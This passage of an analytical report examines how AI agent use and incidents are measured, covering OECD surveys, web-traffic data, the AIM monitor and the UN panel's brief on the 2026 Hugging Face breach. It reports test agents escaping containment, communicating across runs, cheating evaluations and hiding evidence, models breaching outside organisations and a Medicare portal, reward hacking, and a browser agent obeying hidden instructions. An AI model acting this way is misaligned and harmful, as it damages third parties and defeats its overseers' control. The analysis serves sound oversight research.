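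The OECD's *AI surveys of employers and workers* is the survey programme that comes closest to measuring the use of agents at work. In early 2022, the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Employers reported how and why their firms introduce AI, and workers reported what it is like to work with. That round took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't serve as a baseline for today's agents.

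The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with revised questionnaires and more countries and sectors, and it lists a nine-page policy brief on the results, dated 1 December 2026. It describes the surveys only in terms of AI, with no separate category for agents. The wider coverage will give a better picture of 2026 but makes comparison with 2022 harder. If the new sectors use AI less than finance does, average use could fall even if every firm from the first round now uses more. Researchers could avoid this by comparing only the original countries and sectors on questions whose wording has not changed.

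Official statistics have the same gap, though they cover many more people. ITIF (2026), a US technology policy think tank, reports, using the OECD's database on technology use, that 36.8% of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025. The share was more than 75% among students aged 16 and over and 14% among people aged 55 to 75. CX Network's *Generative AI used by more than one third of people across OECD* reports that 20% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 14% in 2024. These headline figures count a firm that has a chatbot draft its emails the same way as one whose agents answer customers unsupervised.

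There is no official figure for agents, so readers will find commercial ones instead. CX Network follows its report on the OECD's statistics with a claim by Salesforce, which sells agents, that most or all teams have adopted them in 69% of UK organisations. That is more than three times the OECD's share of firms with any AI. The two surveys presumably reached very different organisations, so the figures may not contradict each other, but a minister who saw only Salesforce's would get a misleading picture of the average firm.

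The OECD's survey of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) for *Empowering SMEs in the Age of AI* (2026) touches on agents. Portugal Global (2026), the Portuguese trade and investment agency, describes a sample of over 2,000 firms in 12 countries. Most used off-the-shelf AI products, while some were experimenting with more tailored applications, including agents. Inc. Arabia's *A New OECD Report Finds AI Adoption Rising Among SMEs* reports that 61% of the firms used AI, but 76% were still at an early stage of adoption. The sample was not representative, so these percentages describe only the firms that answered. Even so, the survey shows that the OECD can ask SMEs about agents, and including a fixed question in later rounds would be an inexpensive way to start a time series.

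The OECD has also begun to study agents through interviews. A second OECD paper, *Agentic AI in organisations*, came out in September 2026 and draws on conversations with practitioners, according to *Agentic AI Project*, a page by NICT, the Japanese research institute involved in the work. Interviews can reveal why a company kept or removed an approval step, which few surveys would, but they can't show how common either choice is.

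### What web traffic can reveal

Surveys are slow, so the OECD has tried to get more timely data from Similarweb, a company that estimates how many people visit websites. Similarweb uses an anonymised panel of millions of internet users, data that websites share with it, and public information. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, Mollins, Descubes and colleagues (2026) counted monthly visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from February 2024 to March 2026. They removed duplicate visitors and divided the total by each country's population.

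Across the 37 countries in the data, all from the Global Partnership on AI, average use rose from roughly 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% a year later. In Singapore it rose from 36% to 63%. Mollins and colleagues checked their results against two other measures. Their average for the last quarter of 2025 was 27%, compared with just under 33% in a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and 30% in an estimate by Microsoft. Their country figures correlated with Eurostat's at 0.63 and with Microsoft's at 0.78, which suggests the web data rank countries in a broadly similar way.

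This is close to a real tracker for chatbots, with a stable measure, monthly values and known gaps, but it is much weaker for agents. The study leaves out phone apps, AI embedded in other software, and use through an API (the connection through which one program calls another), which is where many agents work. A programmer whose coding agent runs in a terminal never has to open a chatbot's website, nor does a company whose agent reads incoming invoices. When someone does start an agent on ChatGPT's website, the visit looks the same as one from a person asking for a recipe.

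Visit length could be a misleading measure of agent use. Average visits grew from about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 to over 5.5 minutes in early 2026, which Mollins and colleagues read as a sign of more intensive use. That seems reasonable for conversations, but a user who hands an agent an hour of work may type one instruction and close the tab. A shift from chatting to delegating could therefore make visits shorter while the AI did far more work.

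The same method could track some agents more directly. Mollins and colleagues looked at visitors to Character.AI and Microsoft Copilot as well as the three leading chatbots, and they could do the same for the websites of products that are mainly agents, such as Manus. This would give a timely series on interest in a few consumer agents. It would still miss agents used inside companies, and it wouldn't show whether an agent asked before it acted.

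The observatory's other live data cover AI research, investment, jobs and incidents in the news. PPC Land reports that the agentic AI paper calls for indicators that countries could compare, such as trends in job postings, reported incidents, investment and research on agents. The OECD could probably start on several of these by filtering data it already collects. These indicators would show where money and attention are going, but none of them counts users or records what agents are allowed to do without approval. The OECD acknowledges that policymakers need more data on how different sectors adopt and use agents. The Safety Report's sections on agents do not include this gap in their lists.

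### Could developers' own reports form a series?

The Hiroshima reporting framework gets its information directly from companies that build AI. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD runs the framework, through which developers can answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an OECD paper by Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito listed in the economics index RePEc, analyses the responses.

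The framework is about managing risks rather than measuring use. A developer could describe in detail how it tests its agents without saying how many customers use them or what share have turned off approvals. The answers are therefore more useful for comparing companies' safety practices than for tracking deployment.

A common questionnaire is a good start for tracking agents over time, but voluntary participation makes changes in the results hard to interpret. Suppose 20 developers respond in one year, and 10 of them say their agents always ask before spending money. The next year, five more developers join, all with the same rule. The share rises from 50% to 60%, even though no company has changed its product. The share could also fall if cautious companies stopped responding. Following only the developers that answer every year would solve this, but it would leave out new companies, which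 may be the ones that give agents the most freedom.

Companies also have a reason to describe their controls favourably, and the wording of long written answers can change when the controls haven't. A few fixed questions would work better. The OECD could ask every developer whether its agents need approval by default before they make payments, run code or send messages, and whether this has changed since the last report. Outsiders could check many of the answers by trying the product, which they can't do with a claim about the number of users.

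## Can the OECD's incident monitor pick out incidents caused by agents?

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) collects incidents from the news, so it doesn't depend on companies answering a questionnaire. It has listed many incidents that involve agents, but the labels it displays don't separate agents from other AI systems. Counting agent incidents therefore requires searching the titles and summaries, which misses some incidents and counts others several times. AIM may also miss incidents that companies don't disclose, because they may never reach the news.

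### How a news story becomes an incident

The OECD's May 2024 definitions cover harm that results directly or indirectly from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, whether it has happened (an incident) or plausibly could (a hazard). Four kinds of harm count: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

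The definitions cover development as well as use, so AIM can list what a model does in a company's own tests before deployment. They also require actual or potential harm, so if an agent works unchecked for a week and does nothing wrong, its work counts as neither an incident nor a hazard, however much autonomy it has.

Suppose three newspapers report that a shopping agent has spent a customer's savings on washing machine filters. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the story would go through five steps:

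1. Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups the three reports into one event and tags it with concepts. AIM retrieves events with tags related to AI, such as machine learning, generative AI or self-driving cars.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of the event and filters it out if it seems unrelated to incidents and hazards. The larger GPT-4o checks whatever is left.
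3. The models then classify each article from its text, and the event takes the most common result. If two of the three newspapers only warned of what such agents might do, the incident would become a hazard.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and labels from three articles in different outlets. AIM chooses them by how each outlet ranks in its own country.
5. AIM finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new entry.

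AIM runs this process daily on events one to four days old, which makes it far faster than a survey or an annual report.

The OECD gives no error rate for any of these steps, and it warns that it does not independently verify the information. Even a small error rate could matter because few AI stories are about incidents. The OECD says AIM analyses about 1,000 AI events a day and ends up with around 10 incidents or hazards. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 are genuine, and that the models find 9 of them but also wrongly accept 1% of the other 990. AIM would then list about 19 events, and about 10 of them would not belong there. Filtering in two rounds reduces such errors, but each round can also remove genuine incidents. If each round kept 90% of the genuine incidents that reached it, AIM would end up with 81% of them.

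It isn't clear how many entries AIM adds. The page that gives a figure of around 10 a day also gives an average of 30 detected a day. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* puts the average for 2025 at about 330 a month, or 11 a day, which fits the lower figure. The higher one might include duplicates that AIM later merges, but the OECD doesn't explain the difference.

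AIM also switched from older machine-learning techniques to a new method in November 2024, and the OECD is still re-annotating the earlier entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a rise or fall in recorded incidents across that date could come from the change of method.

### No label for agents

Breaches by Anthropic's models in 2026 are an example of how AIM labels incidents of this kind. The first entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), is dated 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed the breaches. A second entry, the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combines them with cases at OpenAI and Meta. A third, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September.

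| Date of entry | Companies | AI system task | Harm types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Other | Human or fundamental rights, reputational |
| 10 August | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Goal-driven organisation | Human or fundamental rights |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Event/anomaly detection | Economic/property, reputational |

The entries also have labels for AI principles, industry, affected stakeholders and business function, but none for agents or degree of autonomy. The task label comes closest, but o3-mini assigned a different task each time. "Event/anomaly detection" describes software that looks for suspicious card payments, not a model that enters other organisations' systems. Someone who filtered AIM by task to find agents would get a different answer depending on the entry they relied on.

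Searching the text works better but still misses many relevant entries. Between 21 July and 6 September 2026, AIM published at least eleven entries about AI models that escaped from tests or broke into outside systems. Seven of these don't contain the word "agent" in the title or summary. The wording can differ even between entries about the same event. The breach of Hugging Face appears in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and, four days later, in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). A search for "autonomous" or "autonomously" would find eight of the eleven but miss both entries that are only about Anthropic.

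A text search also returns entries that are not single incidents. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) is about problems with agents in general, yet it counts as one entry. Entries on other topics can have the same problem. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) treats a whole year's growth in deepfakes as one incident.

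The search is most useful for a failure in a named product. The OECD's *Agent AI Causes Data Breach by Leaking Sensitive User Information* (March 2026) recorded that the browser agent Comet had followed hidden instructions and leaked a user's one-time password. Both the title and the summary make clear that the entry is about an agent the public can use, so it is easy to find.

### When a growing problem gets a smaller share

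The OECD has used AIM's data to study trends, but not trends in agents specifically. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published on 10 February 2026, organises media reports into 14 thematic clusters. Its abstract mentions synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Sorting by theme tends to spread agent incidents across several clusters. For example, a coding agent that leaks customer records might count under privacy, and one that criminals use to break into a bank might count under cyberattacks.

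The paper finds that some themes receive a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others only intermittent attention. A theme's share is useful for tracking media attention, but it can move in the opposite direction from the number of incidents.

Suppose AIM had a cluster for agents, with these results:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent incidents | 20 | 40 |
| All other incidents | 80 | 360 |
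| Total | 100 | 400 |
| Agents' share | 20% | 10% |

Agent incidents have doubled, but their share of all incidents has halved because the total has quadrupled. A cluster's share falls whenever the cluster grows more slowly than the total. A surge in deepfake scams could therefore make agents look like a declining problem even if agent incidents had not fallen. Conversely, the agent share would rise if agent incidents fell by a tenth while all other incidents fell by half.

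The paper acknowledges that its data come from media reports. According to the summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), large AI companies track incidents and share some information about them, but most of it stays confidential. News reports and court rulings therefore give only a partial view of what has happened and where. Three cases that came to light after the paper was published show how long such information can remain hidden.

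### Three cases and their delays

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had refused the agent certain information. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

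OpenAI found the case in a review of its models' behaviour begun after the Hugging Face breach, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The public learned of it on 23 September (24 September in Australia) from reports such as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay. He also said investigators would examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

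Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, starting in April. OpenAI's breach prompted the company to review more than 141,000 evaluation runs, and it found the incidents in that review, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

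The third case involved Google's Gemini. The Ukrainian news item *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life) reports that a Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's models had done the same in April and the company had disclosed it in July. AIM's summaries would repeat such a mistake if their source articles contained it.

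| Case | Event | Public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September | 97 days |
| Anthropic's models | April (first breach) | 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
| Gemini | May | About 19 September | About 111 to 141 days |

The delays for Anthropic and Gemini are ranges because only the month of the event is known. AIM's processing adds at most a few days, so running it more often would hardly shorten the delays. In the Medicare case, 84 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI notified the government, and another 13 passed before the government told the public.

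The delay also affects how a trend looks. AIM's first entry on Anthropic is dated to the disclosure, even though the breaches began in April. If AIM dates the Medicare and Gemini cases the same way, a monthly chart will show all three in late July and September, when companies were reviewing their records, rather than from April to July, when the agents acted. A reader could easily mistake the effect of these reviews for a sudden change in how agents behave.

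Incidents can be dated by when they happened. The AI Incident Database, a separate project in which people review each case, lists the Medicare incident under 18 June. But the figures for past months then keep changing as new cases emerge, so the count for June would have been lower in August than in October.

None of the three cases is clear evidence about agents that customers use. Anthropic's and Google's models were being tested, and Information Age describes the visit to the Medicare portal as part of OpenAI's research.

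### What AIM counts too often, and what it leaves out

At least six AIM entries name Anthropic in connection with breaches during tests, and at least seven refer to the Hugging Face breach. This is probably because, as the OECD explains, AIM adds new articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Important incidents stay in the news longer than that, as investigations open and companies announce new safeguards, so AIM is more likely to count them repeatedly. For example, the entry of 1 September deals partly with Anthropic's response to the breaches AIM had listed in July.

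Entries can also combine incidents. The July entry covers breaches of three organisations, and the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) covers models from four companies. The number of entries could therefore be higher or lower than the number of incidents, and someone would have to read the entries to correct the count.

Other incidents never reach AIM because nobody writes about them, or because the articles don't mention AI. If a small hotel's booking agent double-books a wedding party, the local paper may blame "a computer error", and Event Registry would have no basis for tagging the article as AI. An analysis of news coverage by the AI Incident Database found that factors such as political bias, conflicts of interest and what readers care about influence which incidents get reported. An agent that enters a government website makes a better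 story than one that pays the wrong supplier, even if wrong payments are far more common.

Coverage also differs between countries and languages. When AIM chooses the three articles behind a summary, it considers each outlet's rank in its own country, which keeps a few large international outlets from supplying all the details. This affects only how AIM describes events it has already found. It doesn't help AIM find events in countries where few journalists cover AI, or events reported in languages in which Event Registry follows few outlets.

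### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of agent incidents would not show whether agents were becoming more dangerous, because AIM has no figure for how many agents are in use. Road safety researchers account for the amount of driving by dividing deaths by distance driven. The equivalent for agents would be incidents per million tasks, but nobody publishes the number of tasks.

The number of agent entries in AIM depends on four things, which multiply together:

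*entries* = *N* × *r* × *d* × *k*

Here *N* is the number of tasks that agents carry out, *r* is the chance that a task leads to an incident, *d* is the share of incidents that reach the news, and *k* is the average number of entries for each reported incident. If entries rise from 40 to 120 in a year, the product has tripled, but the total alone doesn't show which factors changed. If *d* and *k* stayed the same, the risk per task fell by 40% if agents did five times as many tasks, but doubled if they did only one and a half times as many.

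In the summer of 2026, *d* almost certainly rose, because OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed old records and disclosed incidents that nobody outside the companies had noticed. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page says that existing data show an exponential increase in AI incidents, but acknowledges that those reported are likely only a small subset. If the share of incidents that get reported is also changing, the increase in reports is a poor measure of the increase in incidents.

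AIM could divide its number of incidents by the number of AI events it analyses. This would correct for some of the growth in news about AI, but it would measure the share of AI news that is about harm rather than the risk of using an agent. Agents would therefore look safer in a month with many product launches, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

A developer can sometimes calculate an incident rate. Anthropic reported three incidents in more than 141,000 evaluation runs, or roughly one in 47,000. This rate doesn't measure the risk to customers, because the runs were tests and many of them may have given the model no chance to reach an outside system. Anthropic could calculate this rate only because it had records of every run, which newspapers don't have.

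### Does news make companies' cooperation unnecessary?

The best argument for a monitor based on news is that, unlike the usage data that companies choose to release, it doesn't depend on their cooperation. A customer who has lost money can call a journalist even if the developer ignores the Hiroshima questionnaire. News can also cover agents that people build from open-weight models, where there may be no company to fill in a form.

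AIM works well for harm that the victim notices, such as a fake video or a drained bank account. The Hugging Face breach was in AIM on 21 July, eight days after it ended. In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, however, the Australian government and two of Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing. Journalists could report these cases because the companies had checked their own records and told someone. AIM needs no cooperation to collect its articles, but for incidents that leave few visible traces, it still depends on companies to find and disclose them first.

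That dependence could distort comparisons between developers. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will have more entries in AIM than one that never looks. If readers treat the number of entries as a safety ranking, companies will have a reason not to search their records.

### What a common reporting form would add

The OECD has designed a form that could fill some of these gaps. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 criteria from four existing sources, including AIM and the AI Incident Database, to 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 were added because they supply other important details.

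Several of the criteria would help to track agents. Someone reporting an incident can state the name and version of the system, the date of the first known occurrence, whether several AI systems interacted, and how widely the system was deployed, from a pilot project to use across sectors or countries. They can also state the system's autonomy, using the same four levels of action autonomy as the OECD's paper on agentic AI. A report on the Medicare case could have dated the event to June and recorded how far a person was involved, if the submitter knew.

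But all of these criteria are optional. The seven mandatory criteria are a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. A company could submit a valid report without revealing that the system was an agent.

The wording of the autonomy criterion is also a problem, because it refers to the system's *maximum* autonomy level, which may be higher than its level at the time of the incident. Suppose a shopping agent can either ask for approval before each payment or pay by itself. If a user approves a payment to a fraudulent shop, the correct answer on the form is still "high", because the agent could have paid without approval. Reports would therefore not distinguish incidents in which a person approved the action from those in which nobody checked it. Also recording the autonomy level at the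 time of the incident would solve this.

There is little evidence so far that anyone uses the framework. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works with the OECD, approved the paper in December 2024. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the framework and planned to try it out through open submissions to AIM, but the OECD still describes the submission process as under development in its account of AIM's methodology.

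The OECD uses parts of the framework to label news reports. AIM's options for business function and AI system task match those on the form, where autonomy comes directly after task. Adding an autonomy label would be easy, but news articles often don't mention whether a person approved an agent's actions. o3-mini assigned three different tasks to Anthropic's breaches, which is a reason to be cautious about using it to infer autonomy. *Agent Incident*, a register run by the AI security company Enkrypt AI, already lets readers filter incidents by autonomy and separates real-world failures from research demonstrations. Enkrypt AI has a commercial interest in the subject, but its register shows that such labels are practical.

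Better labels would not settle who submits reports, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats as one of seven dimensions of a reporting system's design. For agents, developers are often best placed to report because they hold the logs, but they also have the most to lose from publicity. One way around this is to let companies report in confidence. Anti-Corruption Report describes a site by the non-profit MITRE that does this for attacks on AI systems. This may bring in more reports, but outsiders can't check them, and can't use them to follow a trend unless MITRE publishes totals.

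Governments could also require reports, which the OECD's framework allows. Perset and colleagues note that those who adopt the framework may make additional criteria mandatory. A national authority could therefore require the date of the event and the level of autonomy without waiting for the OECD to change the form.

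## What do the United Nations scientific panel and other joint efforts add?

The UN panel has published a detailed study of one serious incident and a review of the evidence that is newer than the Safety Report, but little about how many people use agents. The panel's job is to analyse existing research, not to conduct its own, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). This largely explains the gap, because the panel faces the same shortage of sources as the Safety Report's team. Two smaller joint efforts, a research agenda from Singapore and tests by government AI safety institutes, offer guidance and test results.

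### Agents in the *Preliminary Report*

In its *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools it has. Unlike the Safety Report's definition, this one sets no limit on human oversight, so a shopping agent that asks before it pays could still count. The panel is less careful than the OECD with the wider term "agentic AI", which it uses for anything from one system that browses the web to several that manage each other. A count based on its wording would mix single systems with groups of them.

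The panel's more general definition of AI has also drawn criticism. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that focusing on what a system can do crowds out the question of who set it up to do those things. This question matters to anyone who tracks agents, because if a shopping agent pays without asking, a good record would show whether its maker or its user chose that setting.

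The report's executive summary says that the shift towards agents is under way. Neither the summary nor the section on agentic AI says how many people or firms have made it. The figures that come closest measure other things:

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Over a billion people use conversational AI every week | Uptake of chatbots | The summary names no source |
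| The length of software tasks that agents complete doubles every four to seven months | Capability | METR's series, charted by the research group Epoch AI |
| Agents outperform human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but succeed less often on eight-hour tasks | Capability | RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering |
| AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code | Use of AI inside AI companies | A report of what developers do |
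| Attackers tricked coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts | Vulnerability | A security study |
| Leading AI companies earn over $70 billion a year at current rates | Spending on AI of all kinds | Epoch AI's data on companies |

The 75% figure is the most relevant to deployment, because AI companies' own use of agents is hard to see from outside. But it doesn't distinguish agents from tools that complete a line of code, or show how much of the code people check. A company could reach 75% with an engineer reading every change, or with agents that add code to the product overnight without review.

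The 84% figure is the highest success rate among the attacks researchers tried. It is a good reason to limit what coding agents may do, but it doesn't measure how often criminals attack them.

The panel says more about gaps in the evidence on agents than about their uptake. It describes methods for assessing an agent's capacity for independent action as underdeveloped, and says that evaluations of agents are hard to standardise and reproduce. It also warns that researchers still understand little about the risks that arise when several agents interact. Its proposals for tracking systems after release include usage data from developers, reports from users and incident databases.

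The databases it recommends include the OECD's, which has no label for agents. It also mentions a European Union rule that will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The rule would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that buys washing machine filters.

The panel also says that having a person review every step doesn't automatically improve the outcome, and that people should concentrate on uncertain tasks, ethical judgements and results that can't be checked automatically. A tracker that only counted approvals could therefore overstate human control. For example, it would count 40 human decisions a day if a customer clicked "approve" on 40 purchases a day without reading them.

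### New evidence or the same sources?

The *Preliminary Report* covers more subjects than the Safety Report but adds nothing on the number of agents in use. Its benchmark results run to spring 2026, several months after the Safety Report's evidence ends. Its chart of METR's series also separates two periods, with time horizons doubling every 6.6 months over the longer period and every 4.6 months from October 2024. Those rates equal about 3.5-fold and sixfold growth per year, a difference that a single doubling time of seven months would not show.

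Both assessments take their main trend in what agents can do from METR, so neither independently confirms the other's. On deployment, Bengio and colleagues cite an index of products and two business surveys for their statement that agents are increasingly common, but the panel's summary gives no evidence for its similar statement.

Some of the panel's sources are probably reviews themselves. The panel cites one reference for the claim that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill and for AI's gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and few original studies would cover both. It cites another for its general description of agentic AI and its warning about interacting agents. Readers may have to go through two or more summaries to reach the data behind these statements.

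Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel warns that developers largely assess the safety of their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them for its claims about capabilities. Their example, the doubling time for the length of agents' tasks, isn't the strongest, because METR is not a developer and designs its own measurements. The criticism fits the figure on AI-written code better, since only the companies can know how much of their code AI writes. They also fairly ask how the panel corrects for such sources.

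### The breach of Hugging Face

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, is about a single event in mid-2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately inside closed environments, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

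The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, and that the agents began looking for other ways to satisfy the evaluation. Many of them reached Hugging Face while searching for information that might help. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* explains that no human directed the individual steps.

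| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May to July | Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypass restrictions and communicate between separate runs |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own systems |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, publish their findings |
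| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents' activity also spread to a research cluster at OpenAI.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI noticed anything, going by the date in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Unlike the victim in the Medicare case, Hugging Face had detected and analysed the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI.

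dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* places the hack of Hugging Face "between May and July", but the panel gives those months for everything the agents did in OpenAI's training and evaluations. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Someone who compiled incidents from news stories could wrongly record it as lasting months.

### Whose evidence the brief uses

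The UN panel's brief draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel doesn't claim to have inspected OpenAI's systems or records itself, so the brief is a secondary source on the event.

OpenAI's account is 38 pages long, and the company worked on it with CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR and Redwood conducted an outside investigation, and Pacifici (2026) reproduces the opening of their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed no further information important to their conclusions.

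This is far better access than outsiders usually get, but it lasted only six days. Even if all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each of the 70,000 messages, so they must have relied on searches, samples or software to decide what to read closely.

The evidence is strongest on the intrusion itself, because Hugging Face established it by examining its own systems, without needing OpenAI's records. The evidence on why the agents did it comes almost entirely from those records, so when the panel, OpenAI and METR agree about the agents' motives, they are relying on much the same material.

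### How the panel explains the breach

The brief's argument, as Bengio puts it in the panel's press release, is that loss of control could result from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three came together in this case. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own.

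The three conditions closely match those in the Safety Report's section on loss of control. The brief adds a real case in which to look for them.

The brief's argument is mostly about the goal an AI system serves. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes its distinction between ordinary errors and misalignment. Ordinary errors come from missing knowledge, misunderstanding or chance, and more competent systems make fewer of them. Misalignment means that a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what the user wants, and greater competence can make this worse.

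The panel says that training can lead an agent to reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task, and to reward tampering, which means changing the program that gives the reward. Suppose a developer trains a shopping agent by rewarding it whenever an order confirmation appears on the screen. A weak agent may order the wrong item, and more training will probably help. A stronger agent might discover that it can produce a confirmation page without ordering anything, which is reward hacking. It would be reward tampering if the agent changed the program so that it got the reward without a confirmation page.

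According to the panel, the agents set out to cheat on the evaluation and hide the evidence, a goal no one had assigned them. Escaping the test environment was a step towards that goal. They were able to escape because they had the necessary skills and because several layers of protection failed together: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

OpenAI's account suggests that the agents pursued their assigned goal by unacceptable means, whereas the panel's reading is that they had replaced it with another. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI's August report as calling the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says that it first saw the breach mainly as a security problem and later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned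 strategies to solve hard tasks.

Both readings fit an agent that cheats on a test, but they imply different priorities. If hard tasks push agents towards bad strategies, developers can reduce the danger by removing impossible tasks and setting clearer limits. But if training gives agents goals of their own, these fixes may only hide the problem until the next test. The public evidence doesn't settle which reading is better, and both may be partly right.

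The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control or estimate when one might happen or how likely it is. It also says that this uncertainty isn't evidence of safety, and that stopping these agents doesn't show that humans will keep control of more capable ones. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that at the launch, Bengio distinguished between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree.

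### Misalignment or a failure of management?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make the most direct criticism of the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They question why the panel chose this case and why it treated it as a problem of agentic AI at all. They argue that the brief presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects established tools such as corporate liability.

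The panel acknowledged management failures. Its press release says the immediate lesson is that someone overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and the brief lists the protections that failed. But the release describes the agents' goals as the "more insidious and grave concern", which supports the critics' reading of its emphasis.

The panel's three conditions suggest that both sides have identified a real cause. The agents would have had no reason to leave the test without the misaligned goal, and if the isolation had been sound, they would have cheated inside the test and harmed nobody else. The critics' side of the dispute is more useful for tracking deployment, because an outsider can record who gave an agent access to a network or a payment card but can't yet learn an agent's goals from its product page.

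### Does a test say anything about deployment?

The brief can't show how often deployed agents misbehave, because the agents involved were being tested. OpenAI says the main one behind the breach was a highly capable research model for internal use only. Bengio's remark that this happened in "a real system, not a laboratory" is true of Hugging Face, the victim, but it could mislead readers into thinking that customers were using these agents.

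The share of agents that joined the attack, about 700 of 1,200 or 58%, is also a weak estimate of how likely such an agent is to join one. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, so what one did affected the others. A margin of error of about three percentage points would apply only if each agent had decided independently.

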